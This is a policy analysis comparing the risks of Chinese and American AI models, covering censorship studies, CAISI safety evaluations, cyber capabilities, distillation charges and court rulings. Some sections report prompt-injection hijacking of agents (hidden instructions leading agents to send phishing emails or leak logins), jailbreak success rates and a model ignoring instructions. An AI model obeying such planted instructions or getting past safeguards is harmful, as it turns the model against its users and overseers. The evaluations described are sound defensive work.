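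*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese and four American models using 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity, all in English. The gap between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests.

That difference comes from only eight models. The researchers tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight "Chinese", and about a quarter of them produced a difference at least as large. When they dropped two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points. An agency that had chosen different American models for comparison could have reached the opposite conclusion.

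Their second test is more convincing because it changes almost nothing between requests. The researchers wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the names of the cities and the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62.1 points |
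| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 22.9 points |

The Chinese models' gap is 39.2 points larger than the American models' gap of 22.9 points. The American gap might reflect caution about the safety of organisers in China, but the Chinese gap goes well beyond that. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. Invented city names produced about as many refusals as foreign ones, so place names alone don't explain the result.

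The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about organising than about criticism. The models' behaviour therefore looks more like Chinese censorship than ordinary caution, though Liu and colleagues stress that they can't show that regulation caused the refusals.

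### How translation and general caution mislead

Liu and colleagues repeated their second test in Chinese, on the Chinese models only. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller than in English. But the models deflected more often in Chinese, sending users to official channels or hedging until the answer was little help. Deflections made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help restored some of the gap, but not all of it.

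Translated questions can also mislead if they were chosen based on the model's answers in the original language. Naseh and colleagues kept only the English questions that R1 censored, so the English rate was 100%. They then had GPT-4o translate these questions, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek may have put less effort into Farsi, but the rate in any other language could only match or fall below the English one, even if R1 were equally strict in all of them. A fairer test would choose the questions without looking at R1's answers.

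Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an American model, refused about 83% of an older set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of these prompts asked for something harmful and happened to mention China, so models could refuse them out of general caution, and a high refusal rate was weak evidence of censorship. For their own set, the researchers discarded any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe.

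Some apparent censorship reflects gaps in a model's knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its scoring sometimes counted a response as a refusal when the model had said it did not know the politician. The paper also found that Claude and GPT refused more often when prompted in Chinese, which is another reason to include a domestic model in every language.

### Comparisons across more subjects

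Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the subjects from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

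Differences between Chinese and English prompts were much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models, so Chinese training text alone probably doesn't explain that gap. The gap also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models weren't simply worse. But Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and seven of the nine models date from that year, so the study is better evidence of a pattern than of how any current model behaves.

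CAISI, the US government's testing body, has counted Chinese state narratives in models' answers. CEIAS looked for them in answers about countries other than China. Its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, from Estonia to Kenya. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 started with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

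On the ten topics with the most such insertions, they replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. Kimi's rate rose from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both. These rates overstate how common the problem is overall because they cover only the ten worst topics. The main run flagged 551 of 5,760 answers, just under 10%, and questions about culture and most economic subjects caused few problems.

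CEIAS ran each question once, used Claude to score the answers, and tested no American model for comparison. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, whose providers may add their own instructions, so the results don't show what is in the weights. Still, a foreign ministry that used Kimi to summarise other countries' positions would have reason to worry. A furniture shop mostly wouldn't, unless it sold to Taiwan, since Qwen prefaced even an answer about Taiwanese food with a statement that Taiwan belongs to China.

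### Removing censorship by further training

The American company Perplexity tried to remove R1's censorship and published the result as R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained R1 further on them. R1 1776 did not censor its answers to any of the questions that Naseh and colleagues collected.

Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. They used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate. One picked the original R1 in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. R1 1776 had, for instance, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. Training a model to discuss dissidents freely doesn't teach it much about them, and the model may learn to add the heroic details that such answers usually contain.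 Because the judges only compared pairs of answers, the results don't show how many errors either model made.

Compression may also undo the change. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision but gave party-line refusals again once compressed. A buyer should therefore test the exact file it plans to run.

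*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes another approach, editing or removing the weights most associated with censorship, which reportedly preserves most of the model's ability. It concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but is also not a separate layer that can simply be taken off. That seems right, because a company with money and expertise can remove much of the censorship but needs to check what replaced it.

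### Whether slant passes to derivatives

DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions that R1 censored. Distillation passed on R1's skill at mathematics but very little of its censorship, presumably because few of the examples were political.

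Researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and only 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and to more questions on other Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

DeepSeek's derivatives may also be more censored or biased than these figures suggest. Using different questions and scoring, Rager and colleagues found signs of censorship training in the largest derivative, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. CrowdStrike tested a Llama derivative and found biases in the code the model wrote, so a model can inherit some of R1's biases without its refusals.

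A company might try to prevent this by deleting every political example before training, but research on subliminal learning suggests that this isn't always enough. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. R1 and its Llama derivatives have different bases, so a preference is unlikely to pass between them this way, but one Qwen derivative could plausibly pass a preference to another. The experiment doesn't show that a political view, such as one about Taiwan, would pass the same way in commercial training.

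### Whether slant changes what people believe

Models can change people's minds, at least in experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told GPT-4 to persuade people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. They reported in 2024 that a short conversation with the model reduced that belief by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave Republicans and Democrats political tasks to complete with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. Participants tended to move towards a slanted chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

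Neither experiment used a Chinese model or a question about China. Kimi's answer about Australia probably wouldn't persuade many Australians, because its slogans make the slant obvious. Omissions are harder to notice. Pan and Xu argue that censorship matters most for people who know little about a subject and want background, since well-informed users often ask about Tiananmen only to test the model. Users of a derivative sold under an American name would also have one less reason to be sceptical. There is good evidence that a slanted model could shift opinions, but these experiments don't measure how far Chinese models have done so.

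### American slants and the Chinese mandate

Defenders of Chinese models correctly reply that American models have slants too. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American. It asked each for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in five countries that punish such criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia, and five places that don't. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of the other requests.

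| Model | Restrictive countries | Permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The board ran DeepSeek's models on American-run cloud services with the extra safety filters off, so these refusals came from the weights. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 was less lopsided than Claude. The test pools China with four other countries, which could hide a special sensitivity about China. The board also could not determine why any of the models refused. Several refusals mentioned the user's safety or local law, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable.

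American models also repeat some of Beijing's framing. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had people compare them without knowing which was which. The raters found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects other than China, the split was about even. An audit of 37 countries found that GPT and Claude models tended to give more favourable answers about the governments of countries with less press freedom when asked in the national language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found such bias in every model it tested.

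Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, similarly points out that neither their work nor the board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated an American company. Osmonbekov also notes that Anthropic gives Claude 94% for political even-handedness on its own test.

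Supporters of restrictions answer that a state mandate is fundamentally different from a company's choices or an accident of training. An American developer can let its model answer questions about Xi Jinping, and a customer who dislikes Claude's refusals can switch to Grok. A Chinese developer that offers a public service at home faces legal penalties if it allows forbidden answers.

CEIAS's results give this argument some support. The four Chinese companies' models differed widely on most political subjects, but all did badly when asked about other countries' policies on Taiwan. Even Qwen, usually among the more restrained, gave slanted answers to that question 86% of the time. One would expect this pattern if the state insisted on a few points and left the rest to each company. Switching from one Chinese model to another may therefore not help on the subjects Beijing cares about most.

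The mandate is a good reason to expect the slant to continue and to return in new releases, but it doesn't make a false answer more harmful than the same answer from an American model. American companies can also impose their own views. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission that a change to Grok's software steered it towards a particular political topic. The US government has also set political terms, though only for its own purchases. A 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality.

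Political slant is a serious problem in a model that briefs diplomats or teaches history, but a minor one in a model that sorts support calls. A general ban based on a model's views would raise free speech questions in the United States. The official in Nairobi, who has to choose between models shaped by two foreign countries, could first ask both the same questions about Kenya in English and Swahili.

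## Comparing the risks of foreign and domestic models

Some of the problems in Chinese models have little to do with China. If a hostile customer's hidden instruction tricks the furniture shop's model into sending out other buyers' addresses, the harm to those buyers is the same whether the model came from China or California. The risk that the Chinese government will order a developer to hand over the same addresses, however, comes from the developer's nationality.

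One way to separate the risks of a model's foreign origin from the risks of its weaknesses is to ask whether the same model would be just as risky if a trusted domestic company had made it. If so, a minimum standard for all models would work better than a rule against foreign ones, which would block well-made foreign models and allow badly made domestic ones. Much of the official evidence against Chinese models comes from comparisons with American models that often differ from them in other ways besides nationality.

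### What CAISI's tests found

CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V3.1 and two versions of its R1 model in September 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluation compared them with American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

CAISI tested for agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against an agent. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to be hijacked, the trade publication GovConExec reports, and the hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or gave away login details in the test environment. A buyer can't work out from that ratio how often attacks succeed. If American agents were hijacked once in a thousand attempts, for example, DeepSeek's would be hijacked about once in 83.

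Ten months later, a model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, did much better. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put agents in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever had worked best against each model in practice runs. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attack, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the American closed ones. Zhipu is subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek, so nationality is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's weakness. The amount of work each company put into security seems a better explanation.

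The results on harmful requests changed in a similar way. According to GovConExec, DeepSeek answered 94% of malicious requests and the American models 8% when testers used jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a computer, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

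In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese state narratives four times as often as the American models did. Nationality is probably the cause here, as the studies of political slant suggest. But CAISI tested only for Beijing's claims, so the result doesn't show which models are more slanted overall.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists backdoors and foreign influence among the things the centre should look for. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but it doesn't test for backdoors or foreign influence, the risks that depend most on who made the model.

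### Whether the comparisons were fair

Safeguards, like censorship, can be trained into the weights or added by a hosting company as a separate filter. When CAISI tested safeguards and hijacking for the GLM-5.2 report, the American models had both kinds, as they do for the public. The testers ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no safeguards added. All the American models in that part of the report were closed, so CAISI was comparing complete American services with Chinese weights alone. CAISI did not test Zhipu's own hosted service, and it warns that doing so might give different results.

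This comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to download GLM-5.2 or subscribe to Claude, because the company would get roughly what CAISI tested. It is a poor test of whether Chinese origin makes a model dangerous. Suppose an agency sends the same 100 harmful requests to each of three models. A Chinese open-weight model answers 60, an American open-weight model answers 50, and an American hosted service answers 8. The Chinese model answers 52 more requests than the American service, but switching to the American weights would remove only 10 of those. The other 42 come from the difference between an open model and a filtered service. A company could close part of that gap by adding its own filter to the open model.

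The DeepSeek evaluation was better in this respect because it included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. TechRepublic reports that American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. If that range includes gpt-oss, then open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's much higher rate, and DeepSeek's safety training was probably weak. But anyone who downloads gpt-oss can also train it to stop refusing. CAISI says that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

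CAISI isn't neutral, since its mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. But its unfavourable findings about Chinese models are easier to believe because it also published GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking, which weaken the case against those models.

### Models that can attack other computers

Chinese open-weight models have become much better at hacking. In July 2026 British and American testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders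 and a deliberately included way in, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had initial access.

The same testers asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

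Evaluators often express such gaps in months. CAISI uses the results of many models to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model succeeds at a task with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates when American models reached the ability that a Chinese model has now. In its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones overall. The gap is smaller for hacking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

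In the American capability tests, the testers ran the American models with their outer filters off to see everything the models could do. The public can't use the models that way, so an attacker who can't get past the filters may gain more from a Chinese model than the gap in months suggests.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model that NIST lists as assessed. Zhipu announced it in August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

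The two weeks do not seem to have made the safeguards strong. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they have an interest in that comparison. Others have confirmed that the model is capable, but not how weak its safeguards are. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's,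 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Attackers already use such models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, powered by a DeepSeek model.

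If South Korea had banned Chinese models in August, any bank using DeepSeek would have had to delete it, but the attacker needed only their own copy. Someone willing to break into a bank would probably have ignored the ban, and it would not have applied to an attacker abroad. A ban could make it harder for local criminals to rent a large model from a domestic cloud company, though they could look for a host in another country.

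A ban on use could also take a tool away from defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their own systems. Anthropic had earlier given selected defenders its own hacking-capable model, Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A small hospital without access to such a model could use GLM-5.3 to search its network for vulnerabilities, unless the law forbids it. This objection is weaker where American companies offer defenders better models on reasonable terms.

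An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to someone hacking a bank. But the US government has far more influence over what American companies release, so the danger from foreign models is harder for it to manage. Zhipu decided for itself that two weeks of testing was enough, and the Chinese government was better placed than any other to overrule it. The spread of hacking ability therefore justifies strengthening banks' defences, and perhaps negotiating with China about future releases, but it is a poor reason to stop the furniture shop from using GLM-5.3 to answer customer complaints.

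### Being cut off

According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The committees see this as part of a plan to make foreign customers dependent on Chinese models. Chinese developers sell at a heavy loss with state support, and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The researchers' description doesn't prove that the government has such a plan, but customers would be in the same position if prices rose or releases stopped for ordinary commercial reasons.

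Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the American start-up Lindy moved all the company's traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify have also used Chinese models to save money. But a low price per token doesn't always mean a low bill. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance.

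The US government was responsible for the clearest example of a cut-off so far. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic had to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world, according to Nolan in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. Those who lost access included American customers who had chosen an American supplier to be safe from foreign governments. About two weeks later, Anthropic got permission to release Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July, Kitson reports. OpenAI also scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

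Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 on its paid coding service the morning after Anthropic's shutdown and promised to publish the weights the following week. Nolan notes that the two events were not strictly connected. Even so, a company that had just lost access to Fable 5 could see the appeal of a model it could keep running on its own servers.

Users who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running it after a sudden cut-off, but it will still become outdated. If Beijing ended all exports, the furniture shop could keep using its copy of GLM-5.2 to answer questions about sofas, perhaps for years. A security company that used the same model to look for software flaws would fall behind within months, as attackers moved to newer models. Neither business would get the developer's fixes for weaknesses discovered later.

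The risk of being cut off is worse with a foreign model, though domestic models carry it too. A rival government might cut customers off during a crisis, when it would hurt them most, and foreign customers usually have less chance of challenging the decision in court or at an election. For the official in Nairobi, keeping a downloaded Chinese model as a backup for an American subscription might be safer than relying on either alone.

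### The distillation charge

American agencies have also accused Chinese developers of copying American models. In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had used millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from American models and train their own. The agencies believe the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

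American AI companies restrict access from some regions and forbid some uses of their models' answers. The agencies allege that the Chinese developers got around these rules with proxy services ("transfer stations") and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

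Some of the dates in the advisory can't be right. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models. The mistake is a reason to treat the details with some care, though it doesn't refute the wider charge.

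Even if every distillation allegation is true, the immediate victims are American AI companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI address their three urgent recommendations to those companies, telling them to detect suspicious accounts, alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. The allegations are not evidence that a Chinese model leaks data or contains a backdoor.

The charge does bear on the developers' honesty. Under the CFIUS test, a government could reasonably count a history of false accounts as part of the threat, since a company that deceives its suppliers might also deceive its customers. That is a reason to check a developer's promises about data more carefully, especially for a hosted service, where customers have to rely on them.

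Countermeasures against distillation could also make Chinese models less reliable for American users. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that copying is less useful. If a Chinese developer trains on the altered answers without noticing, its model could learn errors and repeat them in its answers to the furniture shop.

A government might still want to restrict Chinese models to punish their developers for distillation. It should then judge the restriction as a trade sanction, by whether it would hurt the developers. Banning the hosted services would take away paying customers. Banning free downloads would hurt the developers less, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid them nothing.

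### Which risks depend on foreign origin

In this table, "essential" means the risk would disappear if a trusted domestic company had made the same model. Foreign origin is "aggravating" if the risk would remain but be smaller or easier to manage, and "irrelevant" if little would change. The ratings are for a government that trusts its own courts and companies more than foreign ones. A country with no large developers of its own would have to apply them to both American and Chinese models.

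| Risk | Foreign origin | Where the risk is greater |
|---|---|---|
| A rival government demands users' prompts | Essential | Hosted service, because the developer receives the text |
| A developer adds a backdoor on a rival state's orders | Essential | Hosted service, because the developer can target one customer and outsiders can't inspect the weights |
| A foreign state requires slanted answers | Essential | Hosted service, which can add a filter to the slant already in the weights |
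| A government or developer cuts off access | Aggravating | Hosted service; weights keep working but grow old |
| Criminals use the model for cyberattacks | Aggravating, because the victim's government has little say over the release | Weights, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies |
| An outsider plants a backdoor through text on the web | Irrelevant | About the same in both |
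| A hidden instruction hijacks an agent | Irrelevant | Depends on the agent's tools and on any filters around the model |
| The model helps with harmful requests | Irrelevant | Weights, because users can remove the safeguards |
| A careless developer leaves users' chats exposed | Irrelevant | Hosted service |

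## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Current tests can't rule out a backdoor in a foreign model, so a government deciding now must choose what kind of evidence to act on. It could wait for proof that a supplier has done wrong, act on a weakness testers have found in the product, or predict trouble from the laws the supplier must obey.

### Wrongdoing, weakness and legal position

The strictest standard is proof of wrongdoing, such as ByteDance's 2022 admission that employees had obtained journalists' data. An honest supplier has little to fear from this standard, and a government can't easily use it as a pretext for protecting domestic companies. But a competent spy hides the evidence, so proof may come long after the data has been taken.

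A security weakness is easier to establish. NowSecure found one in the encryption of DeepSeek's app, and British evaluators found many in Huawei's code. Outsiders can repeat the test, the supplier can fix the problem, and the same test works on domestic products. But most weaknesses come from carelessness, and a carefully made product would pass the test even if a hostile government could give its maker orders.

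When the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software, it relied mainly on a prediction that Russia could give the company orders and that the software would make those orders useful. Laws are public and usually change slowly, so a prediction based on them also covers future updates, which nobody can test yet. However, a supplier can change almost nothing about its product that would affect the conclusion, and other companies from the same country will tend to be judged the same way. A country worried about the CLOUD Act could reject American companies on the same grounds.

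### Where courts accepted a prediction

American courts ask whether officials obeyed the Constitution and the relevant statute, not which standard of evidence is wisest. When judges review an agency's factual findings, they often look for "substantial evidence", which means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. An agency can meet that test even if the judges would have decided differently.

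Kaspersky sued over the 2017 law that removed its software from federal computers, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) wrote that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), writing that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". The judges weighed a "not insignificant probability" of a breach against the harm it could do. They also noted expert testimony that Russian surveillance law might give Moscow access even without Kaspersky's cooperation.

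This ruling is narrow. The judges were deciding whether the law was a punishment, and they emphasised that the government had stopped only its own use of the software. Everyone else could still buy it until 2024. The judges never reviewed the evidence behind Homeland Security's earlier directive, because Kaspersky had no standing to challenge it. Congress's ban was broader, so cancelling the directive would not have helped the company.

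The ruling against Huawei three years later was also narrow. In the Fifth Circuit's *Huawei Technologies USA, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the company challenged a rule that stops telephone carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers the FCC considers security risks. Huawei argued that a communications regulator had no authority to judge national security. That argument "gives us pause", the judges wrote, as quoted in 600 Camp's *Powers, separated* (2021), but they decided that assessing risks to telephone networks was part of the FCC's job. They dismissed Huawei's complaint about its own designation as premature, according to Justia's *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). The court therefore upheld the FCC's power to designate companies as security risks without deciding whether it had enough evidence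 to designate Huawei.

Courts examined the evidence after the FCC revoked the American operating licences of two Chinese state-owned carriers. The D.C. Circuit found substantial evidence that China Telecom was a security risk and had broken written assurances to the US government. It did not need the classified record to decide this, and it held that the FCC did not owe the company a live hearing. The Ninth Circuit's *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024) upheld the other revocation on similar grounds. State ownership makes it easier to predict that a company will obey Beijing, so the same reasoning would be somewhat weaker against a private developer such as DeepSeek.

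In *TikTok v. Garland*, which reached the Supreme Court in January 2025, TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over Americans' data. The justices replied that Congress may act on reasonable inferences about the future, and that courts owe such predictions substantial deference, especially on national security. They also pointed to China's long record of collecting data on Americans. They upheld the law because of the data TikTok collects, so they did not need to decide whether the fear of propaganda would have been enough. They warned that their ruling was narrow.

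This reasoning applies fairly directly to DeepSeek's app, but not to weights running on a furniture shop's own server. To justify banning those weights, a government would need a different prediction, probably about backdoors, and would have less past evidence to support it.

### Where the government lost

In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included an award Xiaomi's founder had received for services to Chinese socialism, and the company's investments in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that about 500 entrepreneurs had won the same award, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon dropped it two months later. In May he also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping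 company, because Luokung's business with state-owned companies did not show that the Chinese state or military controlled it.

How much evidence a government needs depends partly on which law it uses. The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi failed because the statute it had chosen required evidence of actual ties to the Chinese state or military, and the Pentagon had little. China's intelligence law covers Xiaomi just as it covers Huawei, but that did not establish such ties. The same evidence might have been enough under a statute based on what China could make Xiaomi do.

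Companies have also won the right to see some of the evidence. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them after a CFIUS review. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated the company's right to due process by not showing it the unclassified evidence or giving it a chance to respond. The judges did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and they did not question the president's conclusion.

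Giving a company a chance to respond can prevent mistakes, as it did when DeepSeek explained to South Korean investigators that its privacy policy was wrong about typing patterns.

But Ralls had property in the United States. A developer in China with no office or assets in the United States may have no right to due process under American law. Even a successful challenge may change little at first. In a 2026 case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in the Pentagon's decision to list the company but left the listing in force while officials reconsidered it.

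### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used powers of this kind against an American company by naming Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made two designations under different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing.

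Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no access to its models once the Pentagon was running them, and the government offered no evidence otherwise. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version instead. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

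The Pentagon's remaining reason was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin wrote that, even with maximum deference to the Pentagon, it had no articulable basis for expecting the company to commit covert sabotage. The statute also required officials to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that they had. The Pentagon could, for example, have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

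Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whereas the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary", so the courts were not answering exactly the same question. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

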